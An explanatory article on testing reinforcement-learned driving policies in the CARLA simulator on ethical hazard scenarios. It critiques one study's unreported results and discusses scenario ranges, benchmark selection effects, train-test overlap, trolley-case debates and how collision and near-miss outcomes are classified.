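# Evaluating a Learned Driving Policy on a Small Set of Ethical Scenarios

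## What such a test consists of, with a published example

A driving policy is a program that turns what a car observes into steering, throttle and braking. A learned policy acquires its behaviour in training, whereas engineers wrote the rules of earlier policies by hand. Some researchers train policies to protect people when a hazard appears, such as a child running into the road. They test the policy in simulation on a few such hazards and record how often the car hits someone, and how hard. Vakili, Mashadi and Amirkhani (2025), in *Ethical Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used only three types of hazard and concluded that their policy was safer than a conventional one.

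A common way to train these policies is reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives a number after each one (the reward), and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Nobody shows it the right action, so the reward has to include whatever the designers care about. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers that apply the method in the CARLA simulator. More than 80% of them used model-free techniques, in which the program learns by trial and error without building its own model of how traffic will respond.

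### Closed-loop simulation

The tests discussed here run in closed loop, meaning the policy's actions change what happens next. If the car brakes half a second late, it is closer to the cyclist at the next step and has fewer ways to avoid a collision. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with open-loop testing, which replays recordings of expert driving and measures how closely a model imitates them. Open-loop testing takes few resources and needs no simulator, but the model's mistakes don't affect what happens next. It is therefore a poor fit for hazards, where the consequences of mistakes matter most.

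CARLA is the most widely used platform for closed-loop tests, according to Aghajanzadeh and colleagues. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues built it on a game engine and released it as free, open-source software (*CARLA*, 2017). A server runs the simulated town, with its physics, traffic and pedestrians. A separate client program receives sensor readings from the server and sends back steering, throttle and brake commands. The simulator also supplies information that no real car could have with certainty, such as the exact position of every pedestrian. One reason Dosovitskiy and colleagues give for using simulation is that some situations, such as a child running out in front of the car, are too dangerous to stage. The September 2025 version added wheelchair users to the simulated pedestrians, according to the release note by MattRoweEAIF (2025), *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*.

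### Scenarios, episodes and seeds

A scenario is a type of traffic situation, such as a child who runs out from behind a parked car. A variation is one version of a scenario with fixed speeds, distances and timings. Small differences between variations can change the outcome. Suppose the ego vehicle (the car that the policy drives) is travelling at 40 km/h when a child stops in its path 18 metres ahead. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops with almost 5 metres to spare. If the child is 12 metres ahead instead, the car hits the child at about 16 km/h.

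An episode is one run of one policy through one variation, from the start to a defined end. In training by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, for instance, an episode ended when the car reached its goal, hit an obstacle or ran out of time. A repeat is another episode of the same policy in the same variation.

Whether repeated runs give the same result depends on the simulator's settings. According to the CARLA documentation page *Synchrony and time-step*, every run has the same outcome if the server waits for the client at each step (synchronous mode), the time step is constant, and the user reloads the world before each repetition. The page's example code also fixes the traffic's seed, the number that starts the random number generator. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) repeated runs with cars and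 pedestrians in an older version of CARLA. Under some conditions, positions strayed by up to 59 cm from their average, which is enough to turn a near miss into a hit.

Training has its own seed, which sets the neural network's random starting values and the random part of its exploration. Two training runs that differ only in this seed produce different policies, and one may be noticeably safer than the other. "Several seeds" in a paper can therefore mean several independently trained policies or one policy driven through several random versions of the traffic, which are very different kinds of evidence.

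### What makes a hazard scenario ethical

Ordinary collision avoidance aims to prevent collisions, and a plain count of collisions gives them all equal weight. A hazard scenario becomes ethical when the car's choice affects who is at risk and how badly they may be hurt. Suppose a cyclist swerves into the lane. The car can brake in a straight line and perhaps hit the cyclist, steer into the oncoming lane, or brake so hard that the driver behind runs into it. The chance of a collision might be similar in all three cases, but each puts a different person at risk.

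Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, put the matter as a question of "who is put at what risk", where risk is the probability of a collision times the harm it would do. This moves the subject away from the trolley problem, with its certain deaths, and towards everyday driving. Harm, in their model, depends heavily on how abruptly a collision changes a road user's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the change is

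$$\Delta v_A = u\,\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

where $m$ is mass and $u$ is the relative speed of the two at impact, which depends on how fast each is moving and on the angle between their paths. Put in a 1,500 kg car that hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 m/s and the car's by 0.5 m/s. Had the car hit a stationary car of its own weight, each would have changed speed by 5 m/s, with a vehicle body around everyone inside. Both events count as one collision. This is why the literature singles out vulnerable road users, meaning pedestrians, cyclists and others who have no vehicle around them.

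A car can also shift risk between people without hitting anybody. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) simulated 683 traffic scenarios with a planner that minimised either the car's own risk or the average of its own and other road users' risk. When the planner minimised the average, the car took on 7% to 9% more risk, and the risk to each other road user fell by 8% to 22%. These figures are the planner's own risk estimates, not injury counts, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The direction is still informative, because a planner that minimises only its own car's risk misses chances to protect other people at little added risk to the car.

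### The test by Vakili and colleagues

Vakili and colleagues set out to build this concern for other people into the reward. Their policy is a deep Q-network: a neural network that estimates, for each available action, how much reward will follow from taking it now. If $s$ is the current situation and $a$ an action, the estimate is $Q(s,a)$. After each step in training, the program compares its estimate with

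$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

which is the reward $r$ it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation $s'$. It then adjusts the network to shrink the gap. The discount $\gamma$ was 0.99, so a penalty 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. At first the program acted entirely at random, and the random share fell to 5% over 400,000 time steps. Once trained, it simply takes the action with the highest estimate.

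The network's inputs are the car's own motion, the distance, relative speed and type of each nearby object, and a flag that is set when traffic signals are unreliable. It can do nothing, brake, accelerate, or steer left or right, and it can combine steering with braking or accelerating, which gives nine actions in total. Braking has one fixed strength, so the car can stop gently only by switching the brake on and off between steps.

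The reward at each step is a weighted sum of four terms:

$$R_t = w_1R_{\text{injury}} + w_2R_{\text{passenger}} + w_3R_{\text{damage}} + w_4R_{\text{efficiency}}$$

The injury term penalises collisions likely to kill or severely injure someone, a risk estimated from the collision speed and the vulnerability of whoever the car hits. The passenger term penalises sharp acceleration, harsh braking and extreme steering. Damage to the vehicle reduces the reward in proportion to its severity, and progress along the route increases it slightly.

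The car's ethical choices depend mostly on the weights, as an example with invented numbers shows. Braking in a straight line scores −0.10 for injury, −0.2 for passengers and −0.1 for damage, because the car may still clip the cyclist. Swerving into a parked van scores −0.02, −0.5 and −0.6. Both $w_2$ and $w_3$ are 1, and progress is the same either way. With $w_1=5$, the totals are −0.8 for braking and −1.2 for swerving, so the car brakes and the cyclist carries the risk. With $w_1=20$, they are −2.3 and −1.5, so the car swerves. The choice changes at $w_1=10$. Vakili and colleagues report tuning the weights by experiment so that collision penalties outweighed efficiency, but they do not publish the values, so readers cannot tell how much vehicle damage or passenger discomfort their policy would accept to spare a cyclist.

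The test used three CARLA scenarios. In the first, the car approaches an intersection where the traffic signals have failed and there may be cross-traffic. In the second, a cyclist abruptly veers into the car's lane. In the third, a child chasing a ball runs out from behind a parked vehicle. Each scenario ran "multiple times" with small changes in starting positions and speeds.

They report that the car consistently slowed down at the failed signal before going on. When it could not avoid a collision there, it often took a side impact with another vehicle rather than hit a vulnerable road user. With the cyclist, it generally braked and steered at the same time. It did not avoid every collision, but the impacts were slower. With the child, it braked hard and tried to steer away "in most trials", but "in a small fraction of trials" it was already committed to a manoeuvre, such as passing another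 vehicle, and reacted too late.

All of the results take this verbal form. The only graph of results shows the average reward rising during training, which is evidence that the program got better at collecting reward and leaves open how often the finished policy hit anyone. The gap is plain when the measures that Vakili and colleagues announced stand next to what they went on to report:

| Announced | Reported |
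|---|---|
| How often the car collides in each scenario | Some collisions with the cyclist and the child; no counts or rates |
| Severity, from collision speed and an injury model | Lower impact speeds and injury estimates than a baseline; no values |
| Comfort: mean jerk (how fast acceleration changes) and abrupt steering | Smoother driving outside emergencies, jarring manoeuvres in them; no values |
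| Completion of the route without deadlock or undue delay | Remarks about too much caution; no completion rate |
| "Statistical confidence" from many seeds and variations | No number of seeds, variations or episodes; no confidence interval |

"Most trials" could mean 6 of 10 or 95 of 100, and a report can state the number of trials in one line. For example, Dosovitskiy and colleagues ran 25 episodes for each combination of driving task, town and set of weather conditions, or 400 for each method they compared.

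The baseline (the policy run through the same test for comparison) is described less clearly than the counts. The abstract and conclusion describe it as conventional collision avoidance. In the cyclist scenario it is "a purely efficiency-oriented policy", in the child scenario it is a policy "driven primarily by route progress", and the failed-signal scenario has no baseline. The cyclist and child baselines may well be the same program, but neither description fits a collision-avoidance system, which is the comparison the main claim depends on. A policy rewarded mainly for progress has little incentive to brake for a child, so almost any penalty for collisions would be enough to beat it. Showing that the ethical part of the reward adds something requires a baseline trained just as strongly to avoid collisions, but which treats them all alike.

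Vakili and colleagues count the side impacts at the intersection as the milder outcome, and they probably are milder than hitting a pedestrian. But Tolksdorf and colleagues point out that when the front of one car hits the side of another, the people in the struck car are usually hurt worse than those in the striking car. Without data on who was in those collisions and how fast the cars were going, it is impossible to say how much harm the policy prevented and how much it shifted to other people.

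The design has merits. Vakili and colleagues planned to measure the severity of collisions as well as their frequency, which would distinguish hitting a cyclist at 15 km/h from hitting one at 40. They varied the starting conditions, so the results do not depend on one favorable setting. They also describe failures, and they concede that hard braking may cause rear-end crashes and that the simulation assumed perfect detection of pedestrians. That assumption matters most in the child scenario, because much of the problem for a real car is seeing the child in time. The policy got its information about nearby objects from the simulator, and it is unclear from the paper whether that included a child still hidden behind the parked vehicle.

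So the claim that this policy is safer may be true, but the published evidence does not let anyone check it. To judge it, a reader would need answers to questions like these:

- Did the hazard actually happen in every episode? If a script releases the child at a fixed moment, a slow car arrives after the child has crossed. Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, first check whether the planned interaction occurred and only then judge the policy's response. In their experiments a scripted method averaged 1 out of 3 at producing a planned cut-in, against 3 out of 3 for a method that adjusts the other vehicles as the episode unfolds.
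- Had the policy already met the test variations in training, or while its designers were tuning the reward weights?
- What ended an episode, and what counted as a collision? Vakili and colleagues mention that the car might stop in the middle of an intersection. If the episode ends there, the record shows no collision, whatever the next driver would have done.
- Did the injury estimates come from the same model that shaped the reward? A policy will tend to look good on the formula it trained on.
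- Which baseline drove, and did it face the same variations? Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran a program that ignores its sensors and follows the route at a constant 5 m/s. On a ten-route test it scored 48.6, close to the 53.4 and 52.4 of two well-known driving models.
- How many collisions were there, in how many episodes? Two in 10 and 20 in 100 are the same rate, but the smaller sample leaves far more room for luck.
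- How many training runs stand behind the result, and did the repeats differ at all? Vakili and colleagues ran CARLA in synchronous mode to make it deterministic. If that worked, a repeat of the same variation replays the same episode and adds no evidence.

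## Choosing the scenarios and their variations

Repeating an identical scenario in a deterministic simulator adds no evidence, so all the evidence in a test comes from its variations. The choice of variations alone can change a policy's collision rate from 24% to 85%.

### From a type of situation to a single run

Getting from an idea to a run takes two steps. In the vocabulary of *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018), a functional scenario describes a situation in words, a logical scenario gives each relevant quantity a range, and a concrete scenario fixes every quantity at one value. A functional scenario is what this field usually means by a scenario, and a concrete scenario is a variation. The ranges in between get the least attention in most papers, although they matter most for the result. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving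 Systems* (2025) writes the ranges and the variation as sets:

$$LS=\{(\psi_i,[a_i,b_i])\},\qquad CS=\{(\psi_i,x_i)\},\quad x_i\in[a_i,b_i]$$

Here $\psi_i$ is a parameter, $[a_i,b_i]$ its range and $x_i$ the value chosen for one variation. For the child behind a parked car, the ranges might be 12 to 24 metres for the distance at which the child appears, 5 to 12 km/h for the child's speed and 30 to 50 km/h for the car's. One variation is then 17 metres, 8 km/h and 50 km/h.

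Choosing each parameter's value separately can produce variations with no hazard in them. Suppose the child runs straight across at 12 km/h and needs 3 metres to clear the car's path. That takes 0.9 seconds, but a car 24 metres away at 50 km/h takes 1.7 seconds to arrive, so the child is already clear. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) notes that a logical scenario may also include relations between parameters. This scenario needs a relation that fits the child's speed and starting point to the car's arrival.

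### Grid, random draw, recorded traffic and search

A grid takes a few values of each parameter and runs every combination. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, uses one on a test track for almost exactly this hazard. In its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), a child dummy moves out from behind parked vehicles at 5 km/h. The grid covers six car speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, three points of impact across the front of the car, and day and night, which makes 36 combinations. A grid is good at showing where a car starts to fail, for example between 40 and 50 km/h. But the number of runs grows quickly, and five parameters with six values each need 7,776.

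In a random draw, a program picks each value from its range at random. The share of runs that end in a collision then estimates the collision rate over the whole range, and the error of that estimate can be calculated. Somebody still has to choose the range and the distribution, and a uniform distribution is also a choice. Euro NCAP combines a grid with random draws. The manufacturer predicts the result for every cell in the grid, and the laboratory checks a few cells chosen at random, leaving out those where the manufacturer predicts the worst result. For the child test, the laboratory checks three cells from the standard part of the grid and two from the extended part by day, and the same number from each by night. In further checks, the child moves 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower, starts closer, or follows a path turned by 20 degrees.

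Recorded traffic offers variations that really occurred. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers can find concrete scenarios in test-drive data and assign them to logical ones. With enough driving, the data also show how common each variation is, which no other method offers. But ordinary driving data contain few hazards. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) addresses this by altering recorded trajectories that ended without a collision, so that they end in a chosen type of collision after a chosen time. The starting situations are still real, but their frequencies no longer reflect real traffic.

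In adversarial search, a program runs the policy, changes the variation in whatever direction makes a crash more likely, and tries again. In *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026), one language model writes scenarios for CARLA and a stronger one gives it new directions when the search stalls. About 91% of the resulting scenarios ended in a collision. That figure measures how good the search is, not the car's collision rate, because a good search will find crashes in a good policy too.

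### SafeBench, and what selection does to a rate

*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) is a much larger test built on CARLA. It uses eight types of pre-crash situation from a summary by the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, with ten routes for each. Four programs generated variations on every route. One searched a grid under rules, one adjusted the starting positions of other road users to cause crashes, one altered the paths of surrounding vehicles, and one searched for dangerous paths within constraints taken from expert knowledge. Together they produced 3,140 variations, which the paper calls scenarios.

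Xu and colleagues ran four policies through every variation and kept the 2,352 in which at least two policies crashed. This avoids spending test time on easy cases, but it also means that every rate measured afterward describes performance on variations selected for difficulty. For the generator that adjusted starting positions, the average collision rate rose from 48.9% before selection to 78.9% after. In one scenario type, where the car meets an obstacle while turning, the rate rose from 14% to 92% because the selection kept only 13% of the variations.

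If each selected variation made at least two of four policies crash, and reruns give the same results, those four policies must have an average crash rate of at least 50% on the selected set, however well they drive. Xu and colleagues report averages of 60% to 83% for policies of these four kinds. The selection also discards variations in which exactly one policy crashed, which help distinguish that policy from the others. It keeps variations in which all four crashed, regardless of whether any driver could have avoided the crashes.

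The choice of scenarios can even change which policy ranks first. Xu and colleagues combined ten measures of safety, progress and smoothness into an overall score from 0 to 1. In ordinary traffic, the policy trained with the soft actor-critic algorithm came first with 0.833, and the one trained with proximal policy optimization came third with 0.819. On the dangerous variations, proximal policy optimization came first with 0.622 and soft actor-critic came last with 0.497.

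### The child behind the parked car

The dependence is easiest to see with a policy so simple that its behaviour is known exactly. The car drives at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). A child appears $d$ metres ahead and stops in the lane. After a delay $t$ of 0.2 seconds the car brakes in a straight line at $a$ = 8 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = vt+\frac{v^2}{2a} = 2.8+12.1 \approx 14.8\ \text{m}$$

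If the child is closer than that but further than the 2.8 metres covered during the delay, the car hits the child at

$$v_{\text{impact}}=\sqrt{v^2-2a(d-vt)}$$

At 12 metres this gives 6.7 m/s, or about 24 km/h.

With the same rule, the collision rate depends on the range of distances tested. If $d$ is uniform between 8 and 16 metres, the car collides whenever the child appears closer than 14.8 m, which is $(14.8-8)/8$, or about 85% of variations. If $d$ is uniform between 12 and 24 metres, it collides in $(14.8-12)/12$, or about 23%. Two papers could report these two rates for identical policies, and a reader could not tell that the policies were identical without knowing the ranges.

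### Finding the useful band of difficulty

The range also determines whether a test can distinguish two policies. A second car with the same brakes but a delay of 0.5 seconds needs 19.0 metres to stop, so the two cars get different results only when the child appears between 14.8 and 19.0 metres ahead.

| Distance at which the child appears (uniform) | Collision rate, 0.2 s delay | Collision rate, 0.5 s delay | Difference in points |
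|---|---|---|---|
| 8–14 m | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 8–16 m | 85% | 100% | 15 |
| 12–24 m | 24% | 58% | 35 |
| 14–20 m | 14% | 83% | 69 |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Both cars would appear equally dangerous in a test at 8 to 14 metres and perfectly safe in one at 20 to 30 metres. Running more episodes of either test would not help distinguish them.

The useful distances run from about 12 to 26 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² with no delay needs 12.1 metres to stop, so braking cannot prevent a collision at shorter distances. A slow but competent driver who brakes equally hard after a one-second delay needs 25.9 metres. Beyond that distance, any driver who brakes at least as promptly and as hard avoids the child. About half of the range from 8 to 16 metres is therefore too short to be useful. The one-second delay is a guess, which can be replaced by the delay of a reference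 driver, a model of a competent human.

The limits are harder to calculate when traffic is moving, so researchers use rules of thumb. Ghazal and colleagues label a collision avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the car had 5 metres of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead longer than $v^2/(2\times6.5)+1.5$ metres. By this rule, about 60% of their collisions were avoidable, with 40% in one of their two set-ups and 80% in the other. The set-ups differed in how the car chose its speed. They call the thresholds heuristic, but the exact values matter. At 50 km/h the formula gives 16.3 metres, so if a child steps out 15.5 metres ahead, the distance condition is not met at that moment, even though the car with the 0.2-second delay stops in time.

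*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro et al., 2020) also separates avoidable from unavoidable accidents, to find defects specific to one planner. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) distinguishes hazards that leave only a narrow escape path from hazards that require a quick reaction. This distinction is useful because two variations can have the same collision rate but test different skills.

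Researchers should set the band from physics or a reference driver before the comparison begins. The 14-to-20-metre row of the table comes from knowing both cars' stopping distances in advance, and a researcher who chooses a range this way can make a small difference look enormous. Variations outside the band are also useful. At 8 metres both cars hit the child, the quicker one at 38 km/h and the slower one at 48, a difference that a count of collisions would not show. The easy variations, including some with no child at all, can reveal a policy that brakes hard beside every parked van. It makes sense to report each group separately.

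### When the test repeats the training

A range of scenarios at the right difficulty is still weak evidence if the policy has trained on them. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, tested a planner that learns by imitating a rule-based expert driver. On long routes in a simulated town that also appeared in its training data, it scored 28.6 on a composite measure of progress and infractions. When they retrained it without that town, the score fell to 13.4. Part of the fall may be due to less varied training data, since the town had supplied almost 40% of the original data.

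Other experiments by Gerstenecker and colleagues are more telling because they altered the scene itself. The planner had learned to drive around roadworks. When the researchers moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, it still planned a swerve, as if the obstacle were in its own lane. When they removed the traffic cones but left the warning sign, it planned no swerve. When they placed the car closer to the obstacle than usual, it planned its usual lane change, which was too shallow for the distance, and the car would have hit the roadworks. The planner had learned a fixed reaction to a familiar scene, and that reaction works when the scene is unchanged.

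A policy trained on a child behind a parked car can pass its test in the same way, for instance by braking at a certain distance from any parked car. One remedy is to hold out part of the parameter range, for example by training on distances of 12 to 16 and 20 to 24 metres and testing on 16 to 20. If the policy has learned something about stopping distances, it should handle the held-out distances well. Testing below 12 or above 24 metres is harder and shows more about how the policy copes with surprises.

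The stronger remedy is to hold out a whole type of scenario. If a policy trains on the child and the failed traffic signal, and then handles a swerving cyclist that was absent from its training, it has probably learned something general about protecting people. With three types, researchers can train three times and leave out a different type each time. This triples the amount of training, and strictly speaking it evaluates the training method, because none of the three policies is the one trained on all three types.

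Changing one thing at a time helps. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) describe driving conditions by five factors (surroundings, season, weather, time of day and the kinds of road user present) and build tests that differ from the training conditions in exactly one, two or three of them. Going from country to town cut performance by about 31%, as did going from day to night, while moderate rain cut it by about 7%. The effects did not simply add up when combined, so a test that changes everything at once can show that a policy fails without showing why.

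The test variations can also influence training less obviously, through the designers. If they adjust the reward weights, check how the policy does on the test variations and adjust again, those variations have become part of the training even though the policy never drove them while learning. A final set that nobody runs until the design is fixed avoids this problem. Carmakers face a similar temptation to tune their designs to crash tests. In CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing*, Euro NCAP's van Ratingen says of its older tests at fixed speeds: "We need to step away from those single point optimisations."

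### Forced choices or everyday risk

The argument so far has assumed that the scenarios should use hazards that a good driver can avoid. Many writers on the ethics of self-driving cars have been more interested in unavoidable collisions, where the car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, argues that such cases deserve less attention. As Himmelreich describes it, a trolley case requires an unavoidable collision, a real choice about who suffers, and certainty about what each option will do. Himmelreich doubts that the first two occur together. If the car is slow enough to leave a choice, the pedestrian may die but the passenger will probably only be hurt, so the harms are not equal. If it is fast enough to kill the passenger, there is probably no time left to choose.

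Suppose the car in the braking example steers instead, with a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² after the same 0.2-second delay. If the child appears 8 metres ahead, the car can move sideways by only about 0.6 metres before reaching the child, too little to miss a child in the middle of the lane. At 12 metres it can move about 1.8 metres, which is enough. So when the child appears roughly 10 to 15 metres ahead, the car can either hit the child at reduced speed or swerve into whatever is alongside. The range is smaller in practice because a real car's sideways acceleration takes time to build up. Himmelreich's tension is real, but it leaves some room for forced choices, mostly with unequal harms.

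The third condition is the weakest. Bryant Walker Smith asked in a 2015 piece for Stanford CIS how a car would know the number and condition of the passengers in the next vehicle, or predict exactly what harm will follow. A policy that chooses well when the simulator supplies the outcomes may choose badly when it has to estimate them.

*Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (De Freitas et al., 2020) argues that the dilemmas are too contrived for practical use and should not inform engineering or policy. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (De Freitas, Censi et al., 2021) proposes testing for common sense instead. An ordinary driving test can be short because examiners presume that a person will behave sensibly in situations it doesn't cover, but that presumption is not yet justified for a learned policy.

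Even rare dilemmas would add up across all the miles people drive, which is a good answer to the objection that such cases are rare. Freewheeling's blog post *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* cites Samuel Schwartz's estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. By the post's calculation, even one trolley case per 12 billion miles would mean about 1,000 a year, and a fully autonomous car would need some response to each. The post adds that the general form, a choice between actions that all foreseeably do harm, is not far-fetched. Himmelreich agrees that such cases are rare but does not use this as an objection. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that dilemmas have proper uses in machine ethics, but that it is a mistake to treat them as a benchmark of whether an algorithm acts ethically.

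The two sides would build different tests. A defender of dilemmas would include variations from the 10-to-15-metre window, put a cyclist or an oncoming car in the escape route, and record whom the car hits. A collision rate would be useless because every option may end in a collision. Evaluators would have to state beforehand a rule for which outcome is better, and people disagree deeply about such rules.

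Someone persuaded by Himmelreich would start the episode much earlier, with the car approaching a row of parked vehicles at a speed set by the policy. At 30 km/h the same car stops in 6.0 metres and avoids the child in every variation of both ranges above, but it takes 12 seconds to pass 100 metres of parked cars, compared with 7.2 seconds at 50 km/h. Whether the added safety justifies the delay is also an ethical question, and because a carmaker installs one policy in many cars, the answer applies on every such street. A test that starts at 50 km/h with the child already in view removes the choice of approach speed, so it gives no credit to a policy that would have slowed down earlier.

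For a small test, the second design seems the better use of episodes because most people can agree on its outcomes and it covers the decisions that a policy makes every day. A few forced choices are worth adding as a separate group to find out what the car does, as long as they are left out of the collision rate.

### From three scenarios to the road

Three hand-picked scenarios, like those of Vakili and colleagues, can expose a defect. If a car at 50 km/h hits a child who appears 25 metres ahead on a dry road, the car has a defect. With stated ranges, three scenarios can also support a comparison of policies within those ranges. They cannot represent hazards in general, because the designers chose the ones that came to mind instead of sampling at random from a list of hazards. Often these are the same scenarios they had in mind when they wrote the reward. SafeBench has a better basis for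 its eight scenario types, but running more of its 2,352 variations makes the results more precise only for those eight.

Averaging over the three scenarios also requires choosing how to weight them, and that choice can change which policy looks safer. Suppose policy A hits the child in 30% of episodes, the cyclist in 10% and a car at the failed signal in 10%, while policy B has rates of 10%, 20% and 20%. With equal weights, both average 16.7%. If four in five real hazards were swerving cyclists and the rest were split evenly, A would collide in 12% of episodes and B in 19%. If four in five were children, with the rest again split evenly, A would collide in 26% and B in 12%. Equal weights are convenient, but there is no particular reason to expect them to match the mix of hazards on a real street.

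Every one of these rates is also conditional: it is the chance of a collision given that the hazard has happened. The rate on the road is

$$\text{collisions per mile}=\sum_k h_k\,p_k + \text{collisions outside the listed hazards}$$

where $h_k$ is how often hazard $k$ occurs per mile and $p_k$ is the collision rate when it does. A hazard test estimates only $p_k$. Xu and colleagues cite a figure of one safety-critical situation in about 30,000 miles of driving. If every one of them were a child appearing at 12 to 24 metres, the car with the 0.2-second delay would have a collision about every 127,000 miles. With 8 to 16 metres it would be about every 35,000. Real hazards are far more mixed than that, so neither number predicts anything about a real car, but a 24% collision rate in the test clearly does not mean that a quarter of journeys end in a crash.

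The value of $h_k$ also depends on the policy. A car that follows closely or drives fast past parked vehicles gets into more emergencies. One that brakes for shadows may cause rear-end collisions on an empty-looking road, where no hazard scenario would have started.

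## Recording and classifying what happened in each episode

A collision rate is the number of collisions divided by the number of episodes, so it requires rules for what counts as a collision and which episodes to include. Researchers who set either rule after seeing the results can shift the rate by several percentage points without changing the policy.

### One outcome for each episode

A single episode can fit several descriptions. The car may brake, hit the child at 20 km/h, slide off the road and sit there until time runs out. A fixed order of questions gives every episode exactly one outcome. Whoever classifies the episode stops at the first "yes":

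1. Did the simulator or the test software fail before any contact and before the episode's defined end? *Simulator failure.*
2. Did the car touch anyone or anything other than the road user who created the hazard? *Secondary collision.*
3. Did it hit that road user after losing less than 5 km/h since the hazard appeared? *Collision without useful braking.*
4. Did it hit that road user at all? *Collision at reduced speed.*
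5. Did any corner of the car leave the drivable road? *Road departure.*
6. Did time run out before the car got past the hazard? *Stuck or timed out.*
7. Did the time to collision fall below 1 second, or did the car, while moving, come within 0.5 metres of anyone? *Near miss.*
8. If every answer is no: *hazard avoided with margin.*

The thresholds are conventions, and others would do as long as the researchers fix them first.

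The 5 km/h limit is there because a car can brake without slowing enough to matter. In the earlier example with the child 8 metres ahead, the car with the longer delay braked from 50 km/h and still hit the child at 48. Real models can be this ineffective. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) edited pedestrians and stationary cars into real driving scenes, directly in the vehicle's path, and compared the paths six models planned with and without the obstacle. On one of their two datasets, when both paths led to a collision, four of the models cut their average speed at contact by less than 2 km/h.

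If the car hits the child and then a van, the episode is classed as a secondary collision, so the number of children hit has to come from the contact log rather than the outcome classes. Road departure is not always a bad result, since steering onto an empty verge may be the best way to avoid hitting a child.

The time limit in a hazard test should leave room for the car to stop, wait and drive on, because a tight limit would class a car that waits for a child as stuck. Time limits and slow-driving penalties can also affect benchmark scores. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of scoring Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes. One multiplies the score by 0.70 for each slow-driving infraction. The other measures slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. The same model scored 65.89 under the first and 73.86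 under the second.

The log needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the classification:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Whom or what the car hit | One row per contact, with the type of road user and the time |
| Impact speed | Relative speed of the two just before first contact |
| Action taken | Hardest braking and sharpest steering after the hazard appeared |
| Time of first response | Delay between the hazard's appearance and the car's first reaction to it |
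| Closest approach | Minimum time to collision, and minimum gap with the car's speed at that moment |
| Ending | Time and reason |

Impact speed is the speed of the two parties relative to each other, which can differ from the car's own speed. If a car at 30 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist doing 15 km/h, the impact speed is 15 km/h. According to CARLA's *Sensors reference*, the simulator's collision sensor supplies the time, the other party and the impulse of the impact, but no speeds, so the test program has to log both parties' velocities at every step. Theodoridis and colleagues record the car's speed and state that it is not the relative speed.

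A car may slow down for a bend just as the child appears, so timing its first response to the child requires a comparison with a run without the hazard. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) runs the scenario ten times without the other road users to establish the car's undisturbed path, then restores them and looks for departures from that path. In a deterministic simulator, one hazard-free run is enough. The first response is the first time step at which the braking or steering command differs from that run by more than a set amount.

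### What counts as a near miss

Time to collision is the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and path. Criticality Metrics' *Time To Collision (TTC)* gives the definition

$$\mathrm{TTC}(t)=\min\{\tau\ge 0 : d(p_1(t+\tau),\,p_2(t+\tau))=0\}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predicted positions and $d$ is the distance between them. If the two never meet, the value is infinite. For a child standing straight ahead it is just the gap divided by the car's speed. At 50 km/h with 20 metres to go, that is 20/13.9, or 1.4 seconds.

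A near miss depends on the lowest value in the episode. Suppose the car brakes at a constant rate $a$ and stops with a margin $m$, which is shorter than its braking distance. Then

$$\mathrm{TTC}_{\min}=\sqrt{\frac{2m}{a}}$$

If the child appears 18 metres ahead, the car with the 0.2-second delay stops 3.2 metres short. Its minimum time to collision is $\sqrt{2\times3.2/8}$, or 0.89 seconds, so the episode is classified as a near miss.

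Criticality Metrics lists published thresholds of 1, 1.5 and 3 seconds, and the choice strongly affects how episodes are classified. At this rate of braking, a threshold of 1 second corresponds to a margin of 4 metres, and 1.5 seconds to 9 metres. Over the earlier range of 12 to 24 metres, this car collides in 24% of episodes whatever the threshold. At 1 second, another 33% are near misses and 43% are avoided with margin. At 1.5 seconds, 75% are near misses and about 1% are avoided with margin, so the classification barely distinguishes comfortable stops from tight ones.

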